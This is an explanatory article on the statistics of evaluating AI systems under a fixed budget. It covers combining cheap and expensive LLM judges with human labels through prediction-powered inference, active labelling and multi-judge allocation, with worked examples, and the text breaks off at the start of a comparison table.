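# Routing a fixed evaluation budget between cheap AI judges, expensive AI judges and human labels

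## How can a judge that makes mistakes help to measure an average without biasing it?

Evaluating an AI system often means estimating an average. A developer has thousands of outputs, such as summaries of hospital records, and wants to know what share of them is acceptable or what their average score is. The most trusted method is to have qualified people examine the outputs and to average their verdicts. People are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use automatic judges, usually large language models prompted to grade another model's output. A small model may grade an output for a thousandth of the cost of a human verdict, while a large one that reasons at length may cost fifty times as much as the small one and make fewer mistakes. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide which outputs to send to each judge and which should also get a human verdict.

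An *item* is one output together with whatever the evaluator knows about it before running any judge. A *judge* is any automatic predictor of the human verdict (also called a predictor, rater or autorater in the literature). The human verdict is the *human label*, and the evaluator wants to estimate the average human label over all items. Averaging the judge's scores over all items gives a precise estimate, but it may be wrong because judges make systematic errors. The evaluator can instead average the human labels of a small random sample, which is correct on average but imprecise. Combining the two methods can address both problems.

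### Intervals, coverage and two kinds of average

A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that expresses how far off the estimate may be, and its *width* is the distance between its ends. *Coverage* is the share of repetitions in which the interval would contain the true average if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh random choices. A 95% interval is valid if its coverage is at least 95%. Width matters because a wide interval can leave a decision unresolved. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must exceed some success rate before it moves to the next stage of testing. The evaluator can decide to advance the model if the interval lies wholly above that threshold, but not if the threshold falls inside the interval. In large samples, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either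 side of the estimate. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so an evaluator who relies on labels alone needs four times as many to halve the width.

Confidence intervals around the raw judge average can have poor coverage, meaning that they contain the true average less often than they should. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) took human choices between pairs of chatbot answers from the website Chatbot Arena, in three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same pairs. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, nominal 90% intervals around the raw judge average had 0% coverage in three of the six combinations of judge and pairing. Coverage was nearly perfect in another combination because the judge's errors happened to balance, but detecting that balance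 required the human labels.

The "true average" can mean the average over exactly the items in the benchmark or the average over the wider population they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. If every item has a human label, the evaluator knows the benchmark average exactly, and its interval has zero width. The population average is still uncertain, because a different sample of items would have given a different number. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the formula for the estimate is the same in both cases and only the interval changes. Most work on judges and labelling budgets aims at the population average.

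### Correcting the judge with a few labels

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 items and passes 80% of them. The evaluator picks 100 of the items at random and buys human labels for those. On these 100 items the judge passes 82% and the humans pass 72%, so the judge is too lenient by about ten percentage points. Subtracting that from the judge's overall figure gives

80% + (72% − 82%) = 70%.

This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They call the correction, here minus ten points, the "rectifier". The estimate also equals 72% + (80% − 82%). The judge rated the human-labelled sample two points higher than the whole benchmark, so the sample was probably slightly better than the benchmark as a whole, and the formula lowers the humans' 72% by two points.

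How much precision the judge adds depends on how often judge and humans disagree on individual items, which the three percentages don't show. Ten points of net leniency could arise from 14 disagreements among the 100 labelled items (12 that only the judge passes, 2 that only the humans pass) or from 30 (20 and 10). The gap between the human label and the judge's score on an item is the *residual*, and the interval widens as the residuals vary more. With 14 disagreements, the 95% interval for the average of the 1,000 items is 70% ± 6.7 points, against ± 8.3 from the labels alone. With 30 disagreements it is ± 10.0, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show more generally, in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, that when labels are few relative to items, plain PPI gives a narrower interval than the labels alone only if the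 covariance between label and score exceeds half the variance of the score.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, remove this danger by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on labelled items).

At λ = 1 the estimate is plain PPI, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the bracket is zero on average. If the labelled items come from the pool that the judge has graded, the weight that gives the narrowest interval is the covariance of label and score divided by the variance of the score. If they form a separate sample, the divisor is multiplied by one plus the ratio of labelled to unlabelled items. In the small example it works out as follows.

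| Disagreements in 100 labels | Labels alone | PPI (λ = 1) | PPI++ (best λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 72% ± 8.3 | 70% ± 6.7 | 70.5% ± 6.4 (λ = 0.74) |
| 30 | 72% ± 8.3 | 70% ± 10.0 | 71.6% ± 8.2 (λ = 0.20) |

In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same labels, which introduces a small bias that vanishes as the number of labels grows. PPI++ is therefore guaranteed to be no worse than labels alone only for large samples. In its inventors' simulations with 10,000 unlabelled items, PPI++ was "essentially never worse" than either alternative, and clearly better than both when the judge was of middling quality.

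### Why the errors cancel

So far every item has had the same chance of a human label. Nothing requires this, and an evaluator may prefer to label the items on which the judge is likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a form of the estimate that allows for it. Each item has a known *labelling probability* π, and a random draw with that probability decides whether the item goes to a human. Write Y for the human label, f for the judge's score, and ξ for an indicator that is 1 if the item gets a label and 0 if not. With the weight λ included, as in Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, the estimate is the average over all items of

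λf + (Y − λf) × ξ/π.

Every item contributes its weighted score, and a labelled item also contributes its residual divided by its labelling probability, π. If π is 0.1, the residual counts ten times, because on average nine similar items go unlabelled for each one that is labelled. When π is the same for every item, the formula reduces to PPI, except that it divides by the expected number of labels rather than the actual number.

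That the judge's errors cancel takes two lines. For any given item, whatever its label,

E[ξ/π] = π × (1/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = 1,

and therefore

E[λf + (Y − λf) × ξ/π] = E[λf] + E[Y] − E[λf] = E[Y].

The estimate adds the judge's score once and subtracts it once, so the score cancels out on average. This holds however accurate the judge is, so even a lenient judge, or one that scores at random, leaves the estimate centred on the average human label. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) relies on the same cancellation, with predicted survey answers in place of a judge's scores.

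The argument holds only if every item has a labelling probability above zero, the evaluator knows that probability, and the draw does not depend on the unseen label. If reviewers skip the hard cases, the residuals on labelled items no longer represent those on the rest. Song and colleagues show on housing data that when the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, every method gives biased answers, including the plain average of the labels. They also warn against "double-dipping", or training the judge on the same labels that later correct it. This makes the residuals look smaller than they are on new items, so the intervals come out too narrow. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) examines the dependence this reuse creates in survey sampling, where statisticians routinely fit the predictor on the sample at hand.

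### How wide the interval is

The width follows from a rearrangement. Write e = Y − λf for the residual. An item's contribution is then

λf + e × ξ/π = Y + e × (ξ/π − 1).

The factor ξ/π − 1 is zero on average for every item, whatever its label and score, so the two parts of the sum are uncorrelated and their variances add. The factor's own variance is π(1 − π)/π², or 1/π − 1. If r stands for the expected squared residual on an item, given what the evaluator knows about it beforehand, the variance of one contribution is

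Var(Y) + E[r × (1/π − 1)],

and the variance of the estimate is this quantity divided by the number of items. For the interval, the evaluator takes the standard deviation of the contributions actually observed, divides by the square root of the number of items, and goes 1.96 times that far to each side.

Var(Y) is the uncertainty that would remain if every item had a human label. It comes from sampling the items, so no choice of judge can reduce it, and it drops out when the target is the average over the fixed benchmark. The rest of the variance comes from leaving items unlabelled. The squared residual is multiplied by 19 at a labelling probability of 0.05, and by 1 at a probability of 0.5. Because r is the mean square of the residual rather than its variance, constant leniency in a judge also increases it, so it helps to recentre the judge's scores before using them in this form.

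The formula also shows when a judge is useful. If the judge always predicted the average label, r would equal Var(Y), and the estimate would have the same variance as one made from the labels alone. With uniform labelling, a free judge therefore helps if its average squared residual is below Var(Y). *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a judge that costs a fraction c of a human label, the average squared residual must be below Var(Y)/(1 + c), at least when the evaluator can choose how many items to grade. If it is above that threshold, the best policy is to send every item to the more expensive rater.

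### Older versions of the idea

The ideas behind PPI are older than its name. Mozer shows that the PPI estimate of an average is algebraically identical to the "difference estimator" that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published for survey sampling in 1976, and that PPI++ matches the generalized regression estimator, also from survey sampling. Survey statisticians call the design two-phase sampling, in which a large first sample provides cheap measurements and a smaller subsample provides the expensive one. The principle of taking more labels where errors vary most goes back to Jerzy Neyman's allocation rule of 1934. In simulation the technique is called control variates, and in the statistics of missing data the version with unequal sampling probabilities is called augmented inverse propensity weighting. According to Mozer, PPI mainly added convenient software and extended the method to quantities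 other than averages and to predictions from any black-box model.

The idea had even reached the evaluation of language systems before there were language models fit to act as judges. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, combined human judgments of summaries and answers with automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording between an output and a reference text. They proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric could have a lower worst-case variance. And yet the saving in human labels was only 7 to 13%. Their formula for the factor by which the method cuts the number of labels needed is

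(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgment of an item, and γ is the variance among annotators of the same item relative to the variance of true quality between items. With noiseless labels, halving the cost takes a correlation of about 0.71; for ROUGE on one question-answering system it was 0.31. Annotator noise matters as well. For the overall quality of summaries γ was 1, so that even a perfect metric could have saved no more than half of the labels. Present-day judges have raised ρ. They do nothing for γ, and when the human label is one person's noisy verdict, r cannot fall below that person's noise.

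### Correcting by known error rates

There is an older remedy for a faulty test, which medical statisticians use to estimate how common a disease is. It starts from two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly good items that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of truly bad items that it fails. Given both, one can solve for the share of good items that would produce the observed pass rate:

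share good = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. It is attractive because the judge's error rates do not depend on the share of good items, so one might estimate them from a separate labelled set with a different pass rate, provided the judge makes the same kinds of mistake there.

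The Rogan–Gladen error-rate correction is inefficient when the labels are a random sample of the benchmark itself. In the example with 14 disagreements, sensitivity is 70/72 and specificity is 16/28, which gives an estimate of 68.3%. This is lower than the other estimates because the correction is equivalent to PPI++ with λ set to 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1.84 here, while the best weight is 0.74. This formula gives a worse judge more weight. Chen and colleagues prove that for pass/fail verdicts, plain PPI has a lower large-sample variance than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight attains the lowest variance possible. In their simulations with a judge of 60% sensitivity and specificity, the error-rate intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

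On the Chatbot Arena data, where a random tenth of the comparisons had labels, PPI++ kept coverage close to the nominal 90% even with two weak judges. Its intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for the error-rate correction. But a tenth of the data was only 41 to 49 labels, and the textbook 90% interval from that many labels alone is about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. There is therefore no sign that the judges made the estimate more precise.

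### A running example

An example with 10,000 pass/fail items illustrates the trade-offs between judges. Half the items are labeled pass, so Var(Y) is 0.25. 70% of the items are easy and 30% are hard, and the evaluator can tell which are which before paying for any judgments. All prices are in units of the price of one human label.

| | Price per item | Typical residual, easy items (70%) | Typical residual, hard items (30%) | Average r |
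|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.082 |
| Expensive judge | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.019 |

The typical residual is the square root of r. For a judge that returns only pass or fail, r is its error rate. Both judges are wrong on 1% of the easy items. On the hard items, the cheap judge is wrong on 25% and the expensive judge on 4%.

Suppose the evaluator buys 500 human labels and spreads them evenly across 10,000 items, so π is 0.05 for every item. The labels alone give a 95% interval of ± 4.4 percentage points for the population average. Adding the cheap judge on every item costs 10 more and narrows the interval to ± 2.6. Adding the expensive judge instead costs 500 more, as much as the labels, and narrows it to ± 1.5. Labelling all 10,000 items would cost 10,000 and still leave an interval of ± 1.0. The *per-item budget* is the total cost divided by the number of items,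 which is 0.051 for the labels with the cheap judge and 0.1 for the labels with the expensive one.

The cheap judge's errors are concentrated on the hard items, which these averages don't show. On hard items its r is 0.25, the same as a constant score of one half would get, so it adds nothing there. On easy items it is as good as a judge that costs fifty times as much. The hard items account for more than 90% of its total squared residual, but spreading the 500 labels evenly across all items puts 350 of them on easy ones.

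## With one judge, which items deserve a human label?

Active statistical inference (ASI), the method of Zrnic and Candès, shifts human labels from items the judge probably gets right to items it probably gets wrong. The variance formula determines how far to shift them.

### The square-root rule

In that formula, only the average of r/π depends on how the evaluator distributes the labels. Here r is the expected squared residual on an item and π is the item's labelling probability. The evaluator wants to minimise the average of r/π while keeping the average of π at b, the share of items that the budget can label.

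Raising π slightly on one item lowers its term at the rate r/π². If that rate is higher on one item than on another, the evaluator can narrow the interval for free by moving some labelling probability to the first from the second. At the optimum the rate is therefore the same everywhere, which requires

π = b × √r / E[√r].

The labelling probability is thus proportional to the judge's typical residual, √r, so an item whose typical residual is five times another's should be five times as likely to get a label.

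Under this rule the average of r/π is (E[√r])²/b, while uniform labelling gives E[r]/b. The difference is the variance across items of the typical residual, √r, divided by b. Targeting therefore gains nothing when the judge is equally unreliable on every item, even if it is very unreliable.

Labelling in proportion to r itself is no better than uniform labelling, because r/π then equals E[r]/b on every item, which is also its average under uniform labelling. Easy items get so few labels that the occasional error among them, divided by a tiny π, adds as much variance as the extra labels on hard items remove.

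### Spending 600 on the running example

Take the 10,000 pass/fail items again, with the cheap judge and a budget of 600 human labels. The intervals here are 90% intervals, as in the ASI experiments, so they extend 1.645 standard errors to each side. With labels alone the interval is

1.645 × √(0.25 / 600) = ± 3.4 points.

Running the cheap judge on every item costs 10 and leaves 590 labels. Spread evenly, they give π = 0.059 and a variance per item of

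0.25 + 0.082 × (1/0.059 − 1) = 1.56,

so the interval is 1.645 × √(1.56 / 10,000) = ± 2.1 points.

For targeted labelling, the average typical residual is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. The rule gives

- easy items: π = 0.059 × 0.1/0.22 = 0.027, or 188 labels among 7,000 items
- hard items: π = 0.059 × 0.5/0.22 = 0.134, or 402 labels among 3,000 items

and the variance per item is

0.25 + 0.7 × 0.01 × (1/0.027 − 1) + 0.3 × 0.25 × (1/0.134 − 1) = 0.99.

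The interval is now ±1.6 points (1.645 × √(0.99 / 10,000)). Uniform labelling would need about 1,000 labels to match it. This is the best case, because the evaluator in the example knows both typical residuals exactly.

### The cap at 1

With a large budget, the formula can give a probability above 1. Suppose the evaluator could afford 5,000 labels for the 10,000 items. The rule would set π to 1.14 on hard items and 0.23 on easy ones. The evaluator should then label every hard item and spread the remaining 2,000 labels over the 7,000 easy ones, at π = 0.29, because lowering 1.14 to 1 without raising π on the easy items would leave about 400 labels unused. With many levels of difficulty, the evaluator repeats this step until no probability exceeds 1. When π = 1, the judge's score cancels exactly, so the item contributes only its human label.

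### Estimating the typical residual

In practice, the evaluator has to replace √r with a difficulty estimate made before labelling. For numerical scores, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past labelled data to predict the absolute residual, preferably using data the first model wasn't trained on. For pass/fail labels, they use 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's probability of a pass. This estimate is largest when p is 0.5.

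For a judge that returns only pass or fail, the average absolute residual is the error rate r, whereas labelling should be in proportion to √r. Labelling in proportion to r, even with a perfect estimate of it, gives no gain over uniform labelling. As a precaution, Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with a uniform one so that no item's probability of being labelled falls close to zero, and this also corrects the problem. In the running example, an equal mixture of uniform labelling and labelling in proportion to the error rate gives ± 1.65 points, against ± 1.64 for the exact rule.

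If the judge's score is itself a well-calibrated probability, r is p(1 − p), and the rule makes the labelling probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) mention this alternative in *Pro-Active Inference*. The choice of score matters most for confident predictions. An item with p = 0.5 is 50 times as likely to get a label as one with p = 0.01 if the score is min(p, 1 − p), but only five times as likely if it is √(p(1 − p)). In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) instead use data to learn how the labelling probability should vary with uncertainty.

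### What the ASI experiments found

Zrnic and Candès tested ASI on three datasets in which every label was known. They hid the labels, revealed some to each method at a range of budgets, and compared the resulting intervals with the answer from the full data over 1,000 trials. The baselines were labels alone and PPI, which used the same predictions as ASI but chose items uniformly. Coverage was close to the nominal 90% throughout.

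| Quantity estimated | Labels saved against labels alone | Labels saved against PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Effect of age on income, controlling for sex | about 80% | over 60% |
| Odds ratio between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

The approval figures come from a Pew Research Center survey, with a model that predicted each answer from the respondent's age, education, party and other background. They are the closest to an AI evaluation because the target is an average of yes/no labels. Most of the saving there came from having predictions, and targeting added a quarter on top. The much larger gain on census income came from estimating a regression coefficient. In that case the rule also weights each person by their influence on the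 coefficient, so the result is weak evidence about averages.

A second set of experiments started with a poor model and retrained it as labels arrived. On the Pew survey, the first model was trained on only 10 labelled examples, and using its uncertainty to choose which items to label could give wider intervals than PPI. Retraining after every 100 labels produced a saving of 30 to 35% over PPI. But PPI kept using the original model, so the saving could have come from better targeting, better predictions or both.

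Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, made the missing comparison by rerunning the public code on the same survey with retraining on and every item equally likely to be labelled. Averaged over 10 runs, the intervals were slightly narrower than with the original half-and-half mixture. Two more real datasets and a synthetic one showed a similar pattern, so the saving in the retraining experiment probably came from the better model. They also prove that a constant labelling probability is best, but only among rules that ignore the item at hand. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to ASI, which looks at the item, and the rerun didn't test the savings with a fixed model.

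Wu and colleagues ran a broader comparison on eight datasets with yes/no outcomes, two of them collections of language-model benchmark questions. Their method also labels uncertain items more often, but it can return to any item not yet labelled, whereas sequential ASI decides on each item once, in a fixed order. Their method beat sequential ASI at every budget on five datasets. It beat PPI on only four of the seven datasets where coverage was adequate, and on two it did worse than labels alone. Retraining was again part of the reason. On all three datasets where the method lost to PPI, even one update made the model's predictions worse on average, and freezing the model reversed the loss. An evaluator whose judge stays fixed avoids this problem. On the one dataset with fixed predictions, from the protein model AlphaFold, targeting beat PPI at every budget.

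The eighth dataset contained 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, Wu and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from ASI covered the true value 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform labelling. The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so ASI rarely selected them for labelling. A sample without them gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. The same problem can arise when an evaluator measures a rare failure of an AI system.

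### When the judge costs money too

ASI takes the number of items and the number of labels as given. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos and colleagues) fixes only the total budget and assumes an unlimited supply of items. The judge scores every item at price c, and a human labels each item with probability π. If a human label costs 1, a budget B covers about B/(c + π) items. Raising π corrects the judge more often but leaves money for fewer items.

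Their Proposition 1 gives the best uniform rate. Writing r̄ for the judge's average squared residual, the variance of the estimate is

(c + π) × (Var(Y) − r̄ + r̄/π) / B.

Multiplied out, this contains one term that grows with π, π × (Var(Y) − r̄), and one that shrinks, c × r̄/π. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, at

π = √( c × r̄ / (Var(Y) − r̄) ),

provided that r̄ is below the threshold already given, Var(Y)/(1 + c); otherwise the best rate is 1. The rate rises with the judge's price and with its errors. For the cheap judge in the running example it is √(0.001 × 0.082/0.168), or 2.2%. The budget of 600 would then cover about 26,000 items with 574 labels, for an interval of ± 2.0 points. Going from 10,000 to 26,000 items hardly helps, because the judge's errors cause most of the uncertainty and the number of labels barely changes.

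The condition on r̄ is slightly too generous to the judge. It compares the best mixture with a policy that labels every item and still pays for the judge, whereas a real evaluator could leave the judge out. Setting the best achievable variance against Var(Y)/B, the variance from labels alone, gives a stricter condition:

r̄ < Var(Y) × ((1 − c)/(1 + c))².

At a price of 0.001, the two conditions are practically the same. At a price of 0.05 and Var(Y) = 0.25, the limit falls from 0.238 to 0.205. A judge between those two limits would widen the interval even at its best labelling rate.

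Proposition 2 lets the rate depend on the item. The best rule is again proportional to the typical residual, now with the cap built in:

π = γ√r if √r is at most τ, and π = 1 otherwise.

Items on which the judge is worse than the threshold τ always go to a human. For a given τ, the multiplier is

γ = √( (c + share of items above τ) / (Var(Y) − E[r on items up to τ, counting the others as 0]) ),

or 1/τ if that is smaller or if the denominator is not positive. No formula gives τ itself, so the evaluator tries a grid of values and keeps the one with the lowest product of cost per item and variance per item. If the judge is equally reliable on all items, the rule reduces to Proposition 1.

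In the running example, no item reaches the threshold, and γ is √(0.001/0.168) = 0.077. Under the rule, humans label 0.8% of easy items and 3.9% of hard ones, and the evaluation covers about 33,000 items. The interval narrows only from ±1.64 points with 10,000 items to ±1.56. Producing another 23,000 outputs to evaluate is rarely free, so an evaluator with a cheap judge loses little by keeping the benchmark as it is and choosing only which items to label.

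### Simulations and tests with AI judges

Angelopoulos and colleagues first simulated data for which they knew the best rule exactly. With normally distributed labels, targeting did much better than the best uniform rate when the judge's squared residual varied strongly between items, but no better when it varied little. The advantage over labels alone shrank as the judge's price rose.

Targeting has less room to help when labels are pass/fail. It gains little if the judge is nearly always right, because there are few errors to find, or if the judge is wrong everywhere, because no items can safely skip a human label. In the limiting case, the evaluator knows exactly which verdicts are wrong. If the judge errs on 8% of items and Var(Y) is 0.25, sending every wrong verdict to a human then costs about 8% as much as using labels alone for the same precision. Under the rule of Proposition 2, the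 evaluator sends only a random one in thirteen of them, which lowers the cost to about 3.5% when the judge's price is 0.001. Targeting can also make a judge that fails the condition of Proposition 1 useful, provided its errors are concentrated on items that the evaluator can recognise.

The tests on real data used four datasets. The main test estimated the share of Chatbot Arena comparisons that GPT-4 won against Claude 2.1. Its expensive "label" was also automatic, the majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, and the cheap judge was a small Gemma model trained to predict that vote. The other three tests measured whether a system's answers were correct and supported by their source (AQA), whether summaries were faithful to the original document (Seahorse), and how accurate an image classifier was (ImageNet). In all four, the difficulty estimate came from the cheap judge's probability.

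On Chatbot Arena, the targeted rule reached a root-mean-square error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget that the costly rater alone needed. When the researchers kept only the easiest and hardest quarters of the comparisons, by estimated difficulty, the rule needed about 50%, but it beat the best uniform rate by a wider margin. These evaluations are very small, because labels alone reach an error of five points with at most 100 labels.

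Elsewhere, targeting did little better than the uniform rate. The two were close on AQA, the full Chatbot Arena set and ImageNet, and on Seahorse the judge was so weak that both improved only slightly on labels alone. An oracle version of the rule often did much better, which the researchers take as a sign that better difficulty estimates would help. That gap overstates what is attainable, because the oracle used the actual error on each item, while even a perfect difficulty estimate gives only the expected error. The experiments measured the error of the estimates but not the coverage of intervals.

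### Setting the rule before any labels exist

Both propositions require the judge's average squared residual, its typical residual on each item, and Var(Y). All three depend on human labels, which the evaluator has not yet bought. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the cold-start problem and try two workarounds.

One option is to transfer the settings from a related evaluation. The settings for the 40% result on Chatbot Arena came from comparisons between other pairs of models. This suits a developer who keeps adding new models to the same benchmark, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes on each new model's outputs.

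The other way is to use a burn-in set. The first 200 items all get a label, the evaluator estimates the settings from them, and the rule then determines which later items get a label. The final estimate combines the burn-in average with the later estimate, giving more weight to the more precise one. The improvement over labels alone was consistent but smaller than with transfer, partly because 200 labels already give a fairly precise average.

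A burn-in of 200 labels would use a third of the budget of 600. If the evaluator in the running example learned both typical residuals perfectly from it and then targeted the remaining 390 labels, the combined interval would be ± 1.9 points, about halfway between uniform labelling (± 2.1) and targeting from the start (± 1.6). In practice, the evaluator could not learn the residuals perfectly from 200 labels. About 140 of them would fall on easy items, where the judge errs once in a hundred, and in a quarter of such samples it would make no errors. The estimated residual on easy items would then be zero. If the evaluator used that estimate without adjustment, easy items would have no chance of being labelled, and the judge's errors on them would go uncorrected. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses the wider problem that poor difficulty estimates can make targeted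 intervals wider than uniform ones.

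## If items cannot be told apart, how should the budget be split among judges?

Targeting needs a reliable estimate of each item's difficulty. Without one, an evaluator has no reason to send one item rather than another to the expensive judge, but must still decide how many items each judge scores, how many both score, and how many get a human label. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method, MultiPPI, for choosing these numbers from the prices and the covariances among human labels and judges' scores.

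### Running every judge on every item

The simplest way to use several judges is to run all of them on every item and give each its own weight. With two judges, λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ replaces λf in the PPI++ formula. When unlabelled items are plentiful, the best weights are the coefficients from a linear regression of the human label on the judges' scores.

Gu, Kong and Xia (2026) worked out the theory of this estimator in *Prediction-powered Inference by Mixture of Experts*. With ideal weights, the combined score leaves no more residual variance than the best single predictor, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which predictor is best. As in PPI++, estimating the weights from the labels adds a small bias. Their bound on the resulting error in coverage grows with the square of the number of predictors and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so a large panel of judges needs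 many labels.

They tested the method on simulated data with six conventional predictors, including a random forest and a small neural network, but no AI judges. With 500 labels, the intervals for an average were 2% narrower than those from PPI with the best of the six, 18 to 19% narrower than with the plain average of the six, and 44% narrower than with the worst. Coverage was 94% against a nominal 95%. The gain over the best predictor is small, but an evaluator would know which one was best only in hindsight.

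GLIDE's software tutorial *Multiple Proxies* applies the same estimator to a simulated chatbot that gives false information in 10% of 2,200 conversations. Two simulated judges put the rate at about 5% and 8%. With 200 human labels and both judges, the estimator gives a 95% interval of 6.5% to 12.5%, which is as precise as using 315 human labels alone. The tutorial shows only one simulated dataset and doesn't compare this result with correcting just one judge.

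AI judges often make the same mistakes, which limits what a second or third one can add. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with only a few effective votes. Weak judges may still be worth keeping if their scores are already paid for. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using a limited set of labels to calibrate a whole panel usually worked better than using them to prune it to its most accurate members. Statisticians are also developing methods for predictors of unknown quality. *SADA* (2025) combines predictions even when they are on a different scale from the label. In *Optimal Inference with Black-box Predictions* (2026), Kania, Chakraborty and colleagues construct hypothesis tests that adapt to the predictors' unknown accuracy.

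If a judge's scores are free, adding it can only help, but otherwise it leaves less of the budget for human labels. In the running example, scoring 10,000 items with both judges costs 510, which would leave enough for 90 human labels from a budget of 600.

### Letting different sets of judges score different items

MultiPPI drops the requirement that every judge score the same items. The evaluator divides the raters, human and automatic, into sets that may overlap, and draws a separate random sample of items for each set. Within a set, every rater scores every sampled item. If set I has n_I items and weights λ_I, the estimate is

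sum over sets I of (average of λ_I · scores over the n_I items).

The estimate is unbiased if the weights on the human label add up to 1 across the sets and the weights on each judge add up to 0. Each judge's average then cancels, just as the single judge's did in PPI. Three familiar methods fit this pattern, written here with Y for the human label, C for the cheap judge's score and E for the expensive judge's.

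| Method | Items with a human label | Items with judges only |
|---|---|---|
| One judge (PPI++) | Y − λE | λE |
| All judges together | Y − λ₁C − λ₂E | λ₁C + λ₂E |
| Chain | Y − λE | λE − λ′C on some items, λ′C on many others |

In the chain, the evaluator uses human labels on a few items to correct the expensive judge. The evaluator can't afford to run the expensive judge on enough items to know its average score precisely, so they estimate that average from the cheap judge's scores on many items and correct the cheap judge's errors using a middle-sized sample scored by both judges. Cowen-Breen and colleagues call this a cascade, although no judge's answer triggers a query to another judge.

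### The optimisation problem

The samples are independent, so their variances add. If a query to set I costs c_I per item and the budget is B, the evaluator has to choose counts and weights that

minimise the sum of Var(λ_I · scores)/n_I, subject to the sum of c_I n_I being at most B

and to the conditions on the weights. The price of a set need not be the sum of its members' prices. If the scarce resource is time, for example, judges that run in parallel cost no more than the slowest of them.

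For fixed weights, the best count for a set is proportional to

(standard deviation of its weighted score) / √(its price).

This is again a square-root rule, but it now governs how many items a set of raters scores rather than which items. Inserting these counts gives a variance of

(sum over sets of √c_I × standard deviation of the weighted score)² / B,

and the only remaining task is to find the weights that make the sum in brackets smallest. Standard software solves this quickly because the problem is convex, once the counts may be fractions. Most sets usually end up with no items at all. With several constraints, such as separate limits on money and on human labels, the problem becomes a semidefinite program, which standard software also handles.

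The number of possible sets roughly doubles with each extra judge. Cowen-Breen and colleagues therefore tried a version limited to three kinds of set: each judge alone, all judges together, and all judges with a human label. Its results were close to those of the full search, though the team has no proof that this always holds.

Engineers had already solved the same allocation problem for computer simulations, where a few runs of an accurate model correct many runs of crude ones, and the most accurate model takes the place of the human label. The chain has the same form as multilevel Monte Carlo, which *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes as building its estimate from a telescoping sum of differences between successive models. *Asymptotic Analysis of Multilevel Best Linear Unbiased Estimators* (2020) allows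 any grouping of models and shows that the optimal allocation has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased estimator within the budget. Croci, Willcox and Wright (2023), in *Multi-output multilevel best linear unbiased estimators via semidefinite programming*, recast the problem in the form that MultiPPI uses for several constraints, though the MultiPPI paper cites neither work.

### Splitting 600 between two judges

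The running example needs one more assumption, about how the judges' errors are related. Suppose both judges return only pass or fail, err equally often in each direction, and err independently of each other on items of the same difficulty. The variance of the human label, 0.25, then has three parts:

- 0.175 that the cheap judge's score explains
- 0.059 that the expensive judge's score explains in addition
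- 0.016 that neither explains

The cheap judge costs so little that it should score all 10,000 items, for 10 in total. If the expensive judge scores n_E of these and humans label n_Y of those, the variance of the estimate is

0.175/10,000 + 0.059/n_E + 0.016/n_Y.

Each part of the variance is divided by the number of items used to measure it. An expensive query costs 0.05 and a label costs 1, so the square-root rule sets n_E/n_Y to √(0.059/0.05) / √(0.016/1), or about 8.5. The remaining 590 buys 3,520 expensive queries and 414 labels. The table compares this split with the alternatives at the same budget, each using its own best weights and counts and at most 10,000 items.

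| Method | Cheap queries | Expensive queries | Human labels | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
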